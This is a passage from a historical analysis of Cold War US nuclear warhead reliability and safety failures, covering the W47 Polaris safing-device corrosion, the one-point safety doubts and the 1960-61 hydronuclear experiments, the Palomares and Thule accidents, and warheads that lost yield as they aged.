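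Other production figures also lack a clear source. One often-repeated claim is that the factories made 1,060 warheads of the two regular models between 1960 and 1964, and that reliability problems kept the number in service from ever exceeding 300. If there was such a limit, it might instead reflect how many missile tubes the Navy had to fill, since 300 warheads would arm 18 submarines at 16 missiles each, with 12 left over.

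### A live warhead over the Pacific

On 6 May 1962 the submarine USS Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile with a live W47 at a point in the open Pacific, short of Christmas Island. The missile flew 1,020 nautical miles, about 1,900 kilometres. Its warhead exploded at the intended height of 11,000 feet, some two kilometres from the target. The yield was around 600 kilotons, as the designers had intended for that model. Crews on two other submarines watched through periscopes from about 30 miles away.

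The shot, called Frigate Bird, was part of the large Pacific test series that followed the end of the moratorium. It is the only test in which an American long-range ballistic missile, from land or sea, has carried a live warhead through a whole flight to a nuclear explosion. It was meant to increase confidence in the country's ballistic missiles, and it showed that the warhead could survive launch and re-entry, arm itself in flight and explode at full yield.

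Sceptics had two grounds for doubt. The first, which became known after the test, was that technicians had modified the chosen warhead beforehand, so it was not necessarily typical of the stockpile. Fitting instruments or a means of destroying a stray missile would probably not affect the result, but overhauling the safing device would remove the fault that the test might have exposed.

The second ground would apply even if the warhead had come straight from a submarine. One success is weak evidence about a large number of warheads. Even if half of them had been duds, a test of one picked at random would have succeeded half the time. It would take five successes in a row to make such a high failure rate look unlikely, since the chance of that happening with half the warheads defective is one in 32. Firing five live Polaris missiles to find out was not a realistic option. Miller and colleagues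 note that budgets usually limit a weapon to fewer than ten nuclear tests over its lifetime, including development, and that a statistically meaningful number of tests is impossible.

The test was even less informative because the warhead detonated over the Pacific was at most about two years old, and the fault in the W47 grew worse with time.

### Corrosion in the safing device

Technicians regularly examined weapons sampled from the stockpile. In a large number of the W47s they sampled, the safing device would not complete its arming operation. Miller and colleagues blame chemical corrosion, which eventually caused a serious reliability problem. They conclude that a large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and that the number was growing as the warheads aged.

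Corrosion made the safety device stick before it had finished moving, so the warhead remained wholly or partly blocked when it should have been ready to fire. It did not make the device release the warhead too early, which would have exposed a crew to the danger that Neptune had revealed. A Polaris missile could have launched normally, flown to its target and delivered a warhead that gave no nuclear yield, and the submarine's crew would not have known.

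Sandia's engineers called a component "fail-safe" if its breakdown left the weapon safe rather than armed. The W47's device met that standard because it stuck in the safe position. A designer guarding against accidents would choose such a mechanism over one that slips out of the safe position. But each failure of this kind makes a weapon unusable, and corrosion can cause an unacceptable number of them.

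Engineers could not find a workable repair for the device. Miller and colleagues say only that the problem "did not lend itself to a viable engineering solution", without describing what anyone tried or when the problem was discovered. Popular accounts suggest that it was still serious in 1966, which would mean that Polaris submarines had carried warheads with this weakness for several years.

### How many were duds?

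Livermore's public account gives no figure more precise than "a large fraction." The percentages often repeated come from other sources and are hard to trace.

The best-known estimate is that 50 to 75 percent of the warheads would have failed. Popular accounts usually credit it to *Nuclear weapons safety: The case of Trident* (Harvey and Michalowski, 1994), an article in *Science & Global Security* about the Navy's later Trident missile and the cost of making it safer. The article appeared more than 30 years after the first W47s went to sea, so at best it reports an estimate that someone else had made. The range is compatible with Livermore's wording, but that does not independently confirm it.

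A second figure, that three quarters of the stockpiled warheads of the later, more powerful model were defective in 1966, usually appears without a reference, and I could not trace it to an official document. It may be the source of the upper end of the 50 to 75 percent range, or it may refer to something else, since a warhead could count as defective without being a dud.

Many readers learned the general story from physicist Jack Rosengren's unclassified 1983 study, *Some Little-Publicized Difficulties with a Nuclear Freeze*. According to *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*, a Livermore paper, people frequently cited the study to argue that a complete test ban would make American weapons less reliable. Those citations help explain why the W47 became famous, but they don't establish any of the percentages, none of which can be traced with confidence to Rosengren.

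The people who examined the warheads could not have known the exact share that were faulty, because they were working from samples. If technicians had opened ten warheads and found five with stuck devices, for example, the best estimate would be that half the stockpile was faulty, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 81 percent. Samples like this would be expected to give a wide range, such as 50 to 75 percent, especially if the sampled warheads differed in age.

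### What it would have meant for one submarine

If a submarine carried 16 missiles with one warhead each, and everything else about the missiles worked perfectly, an average of eight warheads would work if half were duds, but only four if three quarters were.

A commander who knew about the problem could aim more than one missile at each target. With two missiles, an attack fails only if both warheads are duds. If half of all warheads are duds, both fail 25 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5), so the attack succeeds 75 percent of the time. If three quarters are duds, both fail about 56 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75), so the attack succeeds about 44 percent of the time.

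| Missiles aimed at each target | Targets one submarine can attack | Chance of success if half are duds | Chance of success if three quarters are duds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 44% |
| 4 | 4 | 94% | 68% |
| 8 | 2 | more than 99% | 90% |

In the worse case, the submarine would need eight missiles to be about 90 percent sure of destroying one target, so its 16 missiles could attack only two targets.

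These calculations assume that the warheads fail independently, which is probably too optimistic. Warheads in the same submarine may well have come from the same production run and spent the same years in the same conditions, so if one had corroded badly, its neighbours were more likely to have corroded too. The average number of working warheads would not change, but aiming two at each target would help less. If both always worked or failed together, the second would add nothing, and the chance of success would stay at 50 or 25 percent.

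Had planners known about the fault, they could have reduced this risk by aiming missiles from different submarines at the same target, preferably with warheads of different ages. Until the samples revealed the fault, anyone who assumed the W47 was as reliable as intended would have expected nearly all 16 of a submarine's warheads to work.

### Two other defects

The W47 also had corroding fissile material, which technicians discovered during routine maintenance. The laboratory could not tell by inspection how much corrosion would matter, so after testing resumed it exploded a device that reproduced the condition. It used the result to set a corrosion limit, and warheads that exceeded the limit were removed from the stockpile while the others stayed.

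The remaining defect was discovered only through an underground nuclear test. The test imitated a nuclear explosion close to an incoming warhead, which a country might use to disable the warhead, and it showed that a material in the W47's primary was vulnerable. Livermore changed the design and ran another nuclear test to make sure that the modified version performed adequately.

Going by Miller and colleagues' description, neither fault made an accident more dangerous. The corrosion developed over time, so a new warhead would not have had it. The vulnerability to a defender's explosion was present from the start, but it would have mattered only against an enemy with nuclear-armed missile defences. In the first years of Polaris patrols, it was a smaller concern than a device that might stick over any target.

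### A new primary

Engineers could not fix the safety device, so Livermore made it unnecessary by replacing the W47's primary with one it knew to be one-point safe. It carried out a nuclear test to certify the new combination. The laboratory had wanted to do this in October 1958 but could not run the tests until the moratorium ended. The W47 stayed in service until the end of 1974.

The defect Miller and colleagues describe could make the Polaris warhead a dud in war. The original primary was unsafe by itself, but nothing in their account suggests that the safing device ever failed to protect against an accident. Their summary list of defects could mislead readers on this point, because it calls the repair an "improvement of one-point safety".

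The W47 was light enough for its missile and safe enough to put in a submarine, but it was unreliable. Losing reliability rather than safety was consistent with the priorities that the Pentagon later set. Miller and colleagues list the warhead requirements in the order that applied in the 1980s: nuclear safety, size and weight, protection against scattering plutonium, operational reliability, and yield. A designer who could not satisfy all of them was supposed to sacrifice the lower ones. That order allowed some loss of reliability, but it was never meant to excuse a weapon that failed half the time. Nobody in 1960 had decided to give up reliability for safety. The designers expected the safety device to work, and learned that it made the warhead unreliable only after corrosion had spread through the stockpile.

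The new primary may also have had a drawback. Kidder noted that inherent one-point safety does not protect against near-simultaneous detonations at more than one point, while mechanical safing can. Sandia's engineers had drawn the same distinction in 1961. It is not public whether the W47's original device gave this wider protection or guarded only against detonation at one point. If it gave the wider protection, and if the new version had no device, the Navy gave up some protection against a very unlikely accident to get warheads that would work.

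## How did the laboratories discover that deployed weapons might not be safe?

Two years before the Navy took the W47 warhead to sea, Livermore knew that its original primary was unsafe. Los Alamos learned of its problem later, when the weapons were already in service. By June 1959 its designers suspected that bombs and warheads they had tested and believed safe might give a nuclear yield in an accident. They had gone back to the results of old tests because the moratorium prevented new ones.

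### The June 1959 memorandum

Los Alamos had been running nuclear tests of one-point safety since the mid-1950s, starting with a Nevada series called Project 56, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the results from the autumn of 1958, some designs that had already given their full yield also seemed to be safe, but others did not, and the designers could not explain the difference. Thorn and Westervelt write that the moratorium gave the designers time to investigate. The designers ran calculations, using both old, fairly crude methods and new, more realistic ones, and added evidence from non-nuclear experiments at Los Alamos.

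Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reporting for the group that designed implosion weapons, wrote that a simplified method of calculation had given a result "of such a grave nature that a report on it seems in order". Whether a weapon was one-point safe seemed to depend critically on where its explosive began to detonate.

This undermined the earlier safety tests, because each of them had set off the explosive at only one point. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident is equally likely to start the detonation in any of ten regions, and that only one of the ten leads to a nuclear yield. Tests in three different regions, chosen at random, would miss the dangerous one seven times out of ten. Yet one accidental detonation in ten would give a nuclear yield, a hundred thousand times the rate allowed by the 1968 standard.

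The finding explained some of the bad results of 1958, but it also cast doubt on the good ones. Osborne and Sayer concluded that several systems in service or about to enter it might not be one-point safe. According to Miller and colleagues, the laboratory had run many safety tests, but they had not been worst-case tests.

The memorandum's warning was unproven because it rested on a crude method, and neither further calculation nor non-nuclear experiments could settle the question. It still cast doubt on four weapon systems that had become operational in 1958. Thorn and Westervelt do not name them, but Miller and colleagues identify the B28, a thermonuclear bomb, as one weapon with the problem.

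Eisenhower had received much more confident advice a year earlier. In early 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that safety controls made an accidental nuclear detonation of a sealed weapon a "negligible factor", since four control mechanisms had to operate before it could detonate. That August an officer told the President that the probability "approaches zero". Both assurances appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The controls probably acted on the weapon's own arming and firing systems, in which case they would have done nothing once a crash had set off the explosive directly, and preventing a nuclear detonation would have depended on one-point safety.

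Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, was less comfortable. In a survey of February 1959 he described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and warned that someone might mistake an accident for the start of a nuclear war. He still rated the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million. Such estimates depend on accurate information about how a weapon behaves in an accident, and four months later Osborne and Sayer gave reason to doubt that information.

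### Grounded bombs and a withdrawn warhead

Factories immediately stopped making some of the weapons, and the services severely restricted the handling of those they already had. Stopping production was a drastic step. Stevens recalls that people at Sandia treated delivery dates as "absolute requirements" and, to his knowledge, had never missed one.

According to Miller and colleagues, the restrictions drastically slowed production and delivery of the B28 bomb, and the Strategic Air Command, which flew the country's long-range bombers, suspended its missions in Europe at a time of high international tension. "In effect," they write, "the B28 was grounded." A related warhead, the W49, armed the Thor and Jupiter missiles and an early version of the Atlas intercontinental missile.

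The W40, a smaller warhead for the Air Force's Bomarc air-defence missile and the Army's Lacrosse missile, reportedly had the same primary design as the B28. Production began in June 1959, the same month as the memorandum. Officials withdrew the warhead in August because of a significant safety problem, then released it again in September with a temporary fix.

The timing suggests that the memorandum led to the withdrawal, but the discovery of the W40's one-point safety problem is usually dated to 1960. The withdrawal may have had another cause, or officials may have acted on a suspicion that later work confirmed. A permanent fix did not reach the services until December 1963.

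Air Defense Command, which operated the Bomarc, seems to have understood the problem poorly. In the command's own history, *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, Ray credits the W40 with a "one-point" safety feature and explains that the term meant the factory had sealed the fissile material in a container. Sealing keeps plutonium from leaking, but it does not stop a nuclear reaction if the surrounding explosive goes off.

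The first Bomarc squadron became operational in September 1959, the month the warhead returned, but the Air Force did not authorise its crews to fit nuclear warheads until April 1960. Ray attributes the delay partly to a fault in the launching equipment. The missiles lay flat in their shelters with nothing to hold them back if a booster rocket ignited by accident, and the Air Force's nuclear safety group had objected to this. The group's members may well have known about the warhead too, but Ray does not connect the delay with any doubt about the W40.

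### Redesign, safing or a small experiment

Thorn and Westervelt saw only two responsible courses for the laboratory, both with serious drawbacks. One was to redesign the weapons to be inherently one-point safe, but the moratorium ruled out the full-yield tests a new version would need.

The other option was mechanical safing, which Livermore had chosen for the W47. Los Alamos considered it very undesirable, and in some important cases it was not feasible. The W47's later corrosion suggests that Los Alamos was right to be reluctant, although nobody there could have known about the corrosion in 1959.

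The services could also have kept the restrictions and done nothing else. Bombs that crews may hardly move are safer, but they are of little use to a bomber force meant to strike at short notice. The restrictions would also have lasted as long as the moratorium, and nobody could predict when it would end.

The hydronuclear experiments grew out of this dilemma. They could show which weapons needed fixing and whether a proposed change would be enough.

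Scientists had thought of such experiments before the moratorium and hoped to carry them out inside a reusable vessel. Early in 1958 Livermore asked the AEC's Las Vegas office to study a vessel that could hold an explosion of up to 300 pounds of high explosive and allow recovery of the fissile material. According to Ogle, much of the design work was complete when testing stopped. But attempts to contain the experiments this way failed, and Los Alamos carried out its experiments underground.

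Los Alamos was slow to start, and Thorn and Westervelt call its initial response "faltering". Many of its testing specialists had already moved to other work, although the moratorium was less than a year old. The laboratory then quickly assembled a new team with support from all its parts, much as it had done for nuclear tests.

### Bradbury wants the President to understand

When the moratorium began, nobody had discussed whether it covered very small experiments that no other country could observe. Officials in Washington had to work out a policy once Los Alamos explained how serious the situation was. On 26 August 1959 the laboratory proposed a series of experiments on one of the doubtful primaries. The first would contain so little fissile material that no nuclear reaction could occur. Each later one would contain slightly more, until the instruments detected the start of a chain reaction,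 and the series would end below an agreed limit on the energy released. The designers expected to judge from the pattern of results how the complete weapon would behave.

Norris Bradbury's condition for the proposal was that his staff be confident that the work was honest and in line with national policy. They also had to be sure that Eisenhower "knows and understands the full implications", whether or not the government announced the experiments.

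Bradbury had good reason to insist on this, since he had opposed one-point safety shots during the moratorium because of their nuclear yield. He had argued in October 1958 that if the halt was worth the technical loss at all, a "trivial addition" such as a safety programme would not change the balance. But he advised the AEC not to raise experiments without nuclear yield in the negotiations, and said Los Alamos would pursue weapons development "by any means we can which does not involve nuclear explosions".

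The experiments Bradbury proposed in August 1959 fell between the two cases. They would not be nuclear explosions in the ordinary sense, but some might release a little nuclear energy. By asking for the President's informed approval, he made sure that he and his staff would not have to decide alone where the line was.

In September, AEC chairman John McCone wrote that Eisenhower had decided to go ahead. George Kistiakowsky, the President's science adviser, later recalled in his memoirs that the government would not announce the plans but would have an announcement ready in case it needed one. Los Alamos immediately began preparing a remote, unused site.

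McCone wrote to the President again on 18 December. He reported that the laboratory would be ready early in January and that no experiment would give a nuclear yield equivalent to more than one pound of high explosive, and he recommended approval. A message to Bradbury dated 31 December stated that Eisenhower had approved the series and that an experiment of this type was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the terms of the moratorium.

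In his public statement two days earlier, the President had referred to "laboratory-type experimentation". Few people outside the programme would have guessed that this could include detonating explosives around plutonium or enriched uranium at the bottom of a shaft.

### Thirty-five experiments

Los Alamos carried out the first experiment on 12 January 1960 and eight more by 11 February, using each to plan the next. It then ran a shorter series on the same weapon but set off the explosive at a different point, the variable that had worried Osborne and Sayer. By 1 April it had repeated the process on another weapon from the stockpile and answered the most urgent questions.

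The laboratory paused the safety work for some months to study how fissile materials behave under extreme pressure. The designers had found one-point safety hard to predict partly because they had poor data on this behavior.

| Date | Subject of the experiments | Largest release of fission energy, in pounds of high explosive |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 1960 | First stockpile weapon, two detonation points | About 0.001 |
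| March 1960 | Another stockpile weapon | About 0.001 |
| After 1 April 1960 | Behaviour of fissile materials | About 0.001 |
| Some months later | A weapon about to enter production | About 0.01 |
| June 1961 | A modified unboosted design | 0.4 |

By the end, Los Alamos had carried out 35 experiments, and Livermore had carried out fewer, in Nevada. The largest nuclear energy release at Los Alamos was equivalent to 0.4 pounds of high explosive, well under the one-pound ceiling and a tenth of the four pounds that specialists accepted as the limit for a one-point safe weapon. Only a few of the experiments reached the point at which a chain reaction can sustain itself. In the Neptune test of October 1958, the W47 device had released more than half a million times as much nuclear energy as the largest of these experiments.

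Los Alamos could act on the results for at least the first of the two stockpile weapons. The results for the weapon about to enter production were, in Thorn and Westervelt's words, "notably discouraging". The experiments showed what a one-point safe version would require, but not what yield it would give. Los Alamos could not certify it without a full test, and the weapon did not become available until well after testing resumed. Finding a design that was both safe and powerful enough took a long series of nuclear tests.

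Thorn and Westervelt do not name this weapon. Their description resembles Miller and colleagues' account of the B43 bomb, which also needed a long series of tests. But other Los Alamos weapons of the period had the same trouble, so the match is uncertain.

The laboratory also studied several other systems. It identified the most critical safety problems and solved a few of them, but in other cases the experiments only confirmed that it would need nuclear tests. The programme ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

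### Did the experiments break the moratorium?

Officially, the experiments did not violate the moratorium. Eisenhower had offered to withhold tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons, and the message to Bradbury stated that these experiments were not such tests. Thorn and Westervelt agree. They point out that no government had officially defined a nuclear explosion, and suggest that the term should apply only when fission releases at least about as much energy per gram as high explosive does. None of the experiments came close to that threshold.

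Some opponents of nuclear testing accepted this too. Kistiakowsky's memoirs brought the programme to wider attention in the 1970s. Herbert Scoville, a well-informed critic of testing, wrote in a review of the book that the experiments were "not bomb tests because there was no nuclear yield". Thorn and Westervelt quote him in support but point out that some of the experiments did produce tiny yields.

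That correction supports the opposite answer. If the moratorium excluded every nuclear yield, however small, then some of the experiments broke it. Bradbury came close to this position in 1958, although he was talking about nuclear explosions. His other objection, that an outsider could not tell a safety test from any other explosion, applied even more strongly to a secret experiment 50 to 100 feet underground. If the Soviet Union had secretly carried out 35 similar experiments, American officials would probably not have accepted its word that they were harmless.

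The first experiment took place 12 days after the voluntary moratorium formally expired, when the United States was bound only by its promise to give notice before it resumed nuclear weapons tests. It gave no notice, so the experiments broke that promise only if they were nuclear weapons tests.

They were not, in the ordinary meaning of those words. Nobody could have used them to develop a new boosted warhead, and their releases were trivial compared with those of even a failed safety shot. The case against the programme is stronger on openness. The government prepared an explanation in case the news came out, which suggests that officials expected others to disagree.

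American negotiators faced the same question when President Carter sought a complete test ban in the late 1970s. After a long argument inside the government, they decided that a ban should still permit experiments of this type, with a limit of 100 pounds, 250 times the largest release at Los Alamos. According to Thorn and Westervelt, most of the officials in the debate did not know about the experiments of 1960 and 1961.

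### The B28's lucky replacement

For the first weapon in the programme, Los Alamos needed a one-point safe design that it already knew would work. By chance it had one, having carried out a full nuclear test of a safer version of the same weapon well before the moratorium. It could therefore change the bombs already in the stockpile and switch production to the new specification.

Thorn and Westervelt do not name this weapon either, but Miller and colleagues tell the same story about the B28. They write that, without data from the earlier test, the bomb would have remained under "onerous operational restrictions". Thorn and Westervelt say the retrofit was possible "only by chance", because the laboratory had tested the safer version for reasons other than preparing for such a problem.

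The W40's history is hard to fit into this account. If the W40 really used the same original primary as the B28, the tested replacement for that primary should have fixed the W40 too, but the W40 had no permanent fix until the end of 1963. Perhaps the replacement did not suit such a small warhead, or the two primaries were less alike than writers have supposed.

### What Palomares and Thule show

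In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided in midair with a tanker aircraft near Palomares, in southern Spain, and four B28 bombs fell. One sank in the sea, and the Navy took months to recover it. Thorn and Westervelt write that the high explosive in one of the other bombs detonated when it hit the ground, but most accounts say this happened to two bombs. The detonations scattered plutonium over farmland but produced no nuclear yield.

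Two years later another B-52 carrying B28s crashed near the American air base at Thule in Greenland. It too spread radioactive material over a wide area without a nuclear yield. Both accidents required large clean-up operations. In 1958 Lewis Strauss, then the AEC's chairman, had warned that a crash could scatter plutonium beyond the area endangered by the explosive itself.

Thorn and Westervelt present Palomares as proof of the retrofit's value, writing that a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely without it. They give no calculation or source. Both men worked at Los Alamos, where Thorn became deputy director, so they may well have had secret calculations to support the number. They were also arguing that a country that depends on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble if it stops testing them, and a dramatic example helped their case.

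Even if the ratio is right, it does not show how likely a nuclear explosion would have been. That depends on how safe the modified bomb was, which they do not say. If the chance without the retrofit was exactly a thousand times greater, the possibilities include these:

| Chance of a nuclear yield from the modified bomb, once its explosive had detonated | Chance from the original bomb |
|---|---|
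| 1 in 1,000 | Certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

If the modified bomb only just met the 1968 standard of one in a million, the original had about one chance in a thousand of producing a nuclear yield at Palomares. A nuclear explosion would still have been unlikely, but that risk would have been unacceptable for a weapon that bombers regularly carried over other countries.

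The Palomares accident is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because a bomb with a 1 in 100 chance of producing a nuclear yield in that crash would produce none 99 times out of 100. The outcome was almost as likely with a far less safe design as with the modified one. The same is true of Thule. The main evidence for the retrofit comes from the hydronuclear experiments and related calculations, most of which are still secret.

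One-point safety addressed only part of the danger. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of another type, the Mark 39. The break-up started the arming sequence in both. A single switch, still in its safe position, prevented a nuclear detonation in the bomb that came closest to one. One-point safety would have made no difference if that bomb had fired normally, because the weapon would have worked as designed.

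Concern about the B28 continued after the retrofit. In the mid-1970s Sandia engineers reviewed the stockpile and listed four weapons that needed attention on a "time urgent" basis because they might detonate in an accident. The B28 was one of the four, according to the National Security Archive. The engineers also concluded that for some accident conditions nobody could calculate how unsafe a weapon was. That conclusion does not necessarily contradict Thorn and Westervelt's ratio, which concerned detonation of the explosive at one point, but it is another reason to be careful with precise-sounding figures for accident risk.

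### Five weapons that had to wait

Los Alamos had no tested replacement for several other weapons. Miller and colleagues list five Los Alamos designs, apart from the B28, that needed nuclear tests after 1961 to resolve one-point safety problems.

| Weapon | Use | What Miller and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| B43 | Tactical and strategic bomb | Los Alamos concluded in 1961 that the primary was not one-point safe under all conditions; a long series of tests led to a safe version |
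| W44 | Anti-submarine rocket | Same problem and solution as the B43 |
| W50 | Pershing I and Nike Zeus missiles | One-point safety problem; same solution as the B43 |
| B57 | Tactical and strategic bomb | One-point safety problem; a nuclear test certified a safe version of the primary |
| W59 | Minuteman I missile | One-point safety problem; same solution as the B43 |

For the B43, the phrase "under all conditions" suggests that the bomb was safe if the explosive went off at some points but not at others, as Osborne and Sayer had feared. The B43 could therefore have passed a safety test and still been dangerous. Miller and colleagues do not say how large a nuclear yield any of the five weapons might have given in an accident, or what precautions the services took while they waited for a safe version, so the weapons cannot be ranked by danger.

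The list understates how common the problem was because it covers only designs that needed a nuclear test after deployment. It includes the B28 for a different fault, even though doubts about its safety had kept it out of normal use, and it omits the W40. A count of warheads with post-deployment safety tests would therefore leave out the weapon that caused the most disruption in 1959.

All five designs came from Los Alamos, which had a reputation for being more cautious than Livermore. But there was an error in the way it tested for safety, and its designers could repeat that error because they applied the same reasoning to each weapon. Miller and colleagues treat the W44's problem as the same as the B43's, which fits this explanation, though similarities between the designs may also have played a part.

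The problem persisted even as computers improved. In 1987 Miller and colleagues reported that a nuclear test had recently been needed to remove a new concern about the one-point safety of a Livermore weapon. They could not identify the weapon because the details were secret.

The five Los Alamos weapons also turned out to be liable to lose yield as they aged, a fault that the hydronuclear experiments could not have revealed.

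## Which warheads turned out weaker than promised?

Hydronuclear experiments could show that a crash might set off a warhead, but they gave almost no information about yield, so a safe warhead could be much too weak without anyone noticing. After nuclear testing resumed, Los Alamos found that the W52, a warhead for an Army missile, produced only a fraction of its expected yield. Two other weapons, the W45 and the B43, produced half their yield once they had aged, and five more designs had the same sensitivity to ageing.

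### Six deaths at Los Alamos

In 1959 the W52, which the Army wanted for its Sergeant ground-attack missile, was nearly ready for production. The warhead's primary used a new, more powerful type of high explosive that Los Alamos was still developing. Accidents with the explosive killed six people at the laboratory that year. Two died while drilling it, and four died in a second accident at the site where the laboratory burned waste explosive.

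According to Ramsay and Goldie's 1998 review of 116 incidents at Los Alamos, *A Working Man's Analysis of Incidents and Accidents with Explosives*, the laboratory did not yet require formal written procedures for such work. In their chronology, a suggestion to introduce written procedures came between the two accidents. After the second, work could restart only under approved procedures. The two accidents caused six of the nine deaths that Ramsay and Goldie list from 1946 to 1997.

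The W52's original explosive proved unexpectedly easy to set off by accident, which one-point safety does not prevent. Because soldiers would have to load, transport and maintain the warhead in the field, Los Alamos replaced the explosive with a less sensitive but somewhat less powerful one.

A weaker explosive changes how the whole warhead behaves. Before October 1958, the laboratory would have checked the new version with a nuclear test. In 1959 the moratorium prevented this, so the laboratory relied on computer calculations and hydrodynamic experiments, in which explosive drives metal parts inward without a nuclear explosion while instruments record the motion.

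### Confidence without a test

The Los Alamos designers had high confidence in the new version of the W52. Testing resumed in September 1961, but they did not test the warhead immediately, and it entered the stockpile in April 1962. Miller and colleagues report that when it was tested, its yield was too low to be militarily acceptable. The laboratory redesigned the warhead and tested it successfully within three months of the failure, and the new design then entered the stockpile.

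Miller and colleagues do not say what fraction of its promised yield the W52 produced, but the Army's position suggests the loss was large. By the cube-root rule that Eisenhower quoted to Strauss, a warhead that produces a tenth of its promised yield still does a little under half the damage it would at full yield.

The moratorium kept Los Alamos from testing the new explosive in 1959 and 1960, but American testing had been under way again for more than six months when the warhead reached the Army untested in April 1962. The repair took three months, so a test in the autumn of 1961 might have let the laboratory deliver a working W52 on the original date. Los Alamos had many other designs waiting for tests by then, and some may have seemed more urgent, but the only reason Miller and colleagues give for the delay is the designers' confidence.

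The moratorium may have contributed to that confidence. Fetter's (1992) chapter *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* distinguishes the actual reliability of weapons from the confidence that those responsible for them have in it. Scientists can have complete confidence in a bad weapon or lose confidence in a good one. He suggests that a halt in testing might make scientists more sure of their theories, because no experiment can prove them wrong. He was writing about a possible future ban and did not apply the idea to the W52, but it fits the case well.

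### What the experiments could not show

A hydrodynamic experiment ends where the nuclear explosion would begin. It can show whether the explosive pushes the metal inward as expected, and the W52's designers were evidently satisfied with their results. They had only calculations for the rest of the explosion, and an error early in a calculation makes every later part less accurate.

Boosting makes such errors more serious. A modest shortfall in the early fission yield can greatly reduce the boost. In a two-stage weapon, a weak primary may then fail to set off the second stage properly. Miller and colleagues do not say where in this sequence the W52 failed, but it shows how a "somewhat less energetic" explosive could reduce the yield by far more than the difference in its power would suggest.

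Designers reduced these errors by adjusting their calculations to match past nuclear tests. This worked best when a new design resembled those already tested. The W52's designers had changed the explosive, which probably made earlier test results a poorer guide.

The problem persisted even with better computers. Years later, Los Alamos fired a final test of the W80, a warhead for air-launched cruise missiles, at the lowest temperature it was supposed to withstand. The warhead had passed hydrodynamic experiments at that temperature, but its primary gave only a small fraction of the expected yield, too little to set off the second stage. In 1987 designers still could not reproduce the failure by calculating from basic physics. Los Alamos had been wrongly confident in the W80 too, but it ran this test before the warhead entered the stockpile.

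Livermore had a milder surprise with the W68, the warhead for the Navy's Poseidon missile, when it replaced the warhead's decomposing explosive. The laboratory had already tested a version of the W68 with the new explosive, so it had much better evidence than Los Alamos had for the W52. But a test of the rebuilt warhead gave less than the expected yield. Several other materials had also changed, and Livermore could not identify the cause. It accepted the lower yield but insisted that the Navy keep to a strict maintenance schedule.

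These later cases make the W52's failure look less like the result of careless calculations. Miller and colleagues write that experienced designers in 1987 would not change a warhead's explosive without a nuclear test. They were defending testing before Congress, but they were also conceding that a weapons laboratory had once been overconfident.

### Half the yield with age

The W52 was weak when it was delivered, but the W45 worked when new. Livermore developed the W45 partly during the moratorium, and it entered the stockpile in 1962. The Navy used it on the Terrier missile, and the Army used it on the Little John missile and in a demolition charge. Its designers believed that they had tested it well, but *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* lists the W45, the W52 and the Polaris warhead among the weapons that entered the stockpile without adequate testing.

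After the moratorium, Livermore tested an aged W45, which gave only half its expected yield because of radioactive decay in one component. The laboratory then needed five nuclear tests to establish each version's yield and how the services should maintain the warhead. That was a large number for one fault, since a weapon usually had few tests.

Los Alamos learned about the same problem from the B43 bomb. It fired an aged B43 to see whether the bombs could stay in service longer than planned, and the bomb again produced half the expected yield. Miller and colleagues write that this "was a shock", partly because the result applied to all similar weapons in the stockpile.

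### Why measuring the decay was not enough

Miller and colleagues do not name the component that aged, but the tritium in boosted primaries is an obvious candidate. Tritium decays at a known rate. Half of it is gone in a little over 12 years, so about 80 percent is left after four years. Scientists in 1960 could have calculated this loss and confirmed it by laboratory measurement.

Neither the calculation nor the measurement gives the yield of a warhead with 80 percent of its tritium. Yield need not fall in proportion to the tritium left, because the steps of a nuclear explosion depend on one another and each has only billionths of a second to work. A warhead with plenty of margin might still give its full yield, while one with little margin might lose half of it. The margin depends on the design, and designers who wanted small, light warheads had reasons to keep it narrow.

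Any calculation of the effect would have relied on the least understood part of the explosion. Tests of new warheads could not correct the calculation, because the fault made no difference until the warheads aged. Inspection would not have helped, although it later revealed the corroded safing device in the Polaris warhead. A technician who opened an old W45 would have found a component that had decayed as much as expected.

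The laboratories also had little experience with old weapons. By 1958 the United States had retired 11 designs at an average age of less than four and a half years. James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, told senators in 1997 that this practice had continued for decades. In the Senate hearing record, *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), he quotes a 1978 report that credited reliability partly to "the retirement of old weapons before they have begun to deteriorate." Because most weapons were replaced so early, designers did not learn how they aged.

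### One fault in seven designs

The W45 was the only Livermore weapon with this sensitivity. The others, all from Los Alamos, were the B43, the B28 bomb and its W49 missile version, the W44, W50 and W59 missile warheads, and the B57 bomb. Miller and colleagues call this a "common-mode" problem, meaning that one cause affected many weapons. Planners can normally substitute another type for a faulty one, but here the replacement might have had the same fault.

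The seven designs were probably not equally weak. Miller and colleagues report a measured loss of half the yield only for the W45 and the B43. For the W50 and W59, they mention only "concerns". When Los Alamos tested an aged version of the B28 and W49, the result supported the existing maintenance procedure, though the laboratory later changed that procedure as its understanding improved.

In most cases the remedy was maintenance. Miller and colleagues do not describe the procedures, but the services already replaced limited-life components on a schedule, and replacing a decaying part more often would keep it fresh. The services could have done this as a precaution during the moratorium, without a nuclear test, but nobody seems to have suspected the fault. If the moratorium had continued, warheads might have stayed in service after they became too old to work properly, without anyone knowing.

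The B43's fault was much less serious than the corrosion in the Polaris warhead. An aged B43 would still have destroyed most of its intended target area. The lost yield mattered more where a military plan depended on the full yield, which may be why weapon scientists worried about some uses more than others.

The W45 had a second ageing fault, unrelated to radioactivity. Its explosive permanently changed shape over time. Livermore modified the explosive and had to certify the new design with another nuclear test.

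### How many designs were affected

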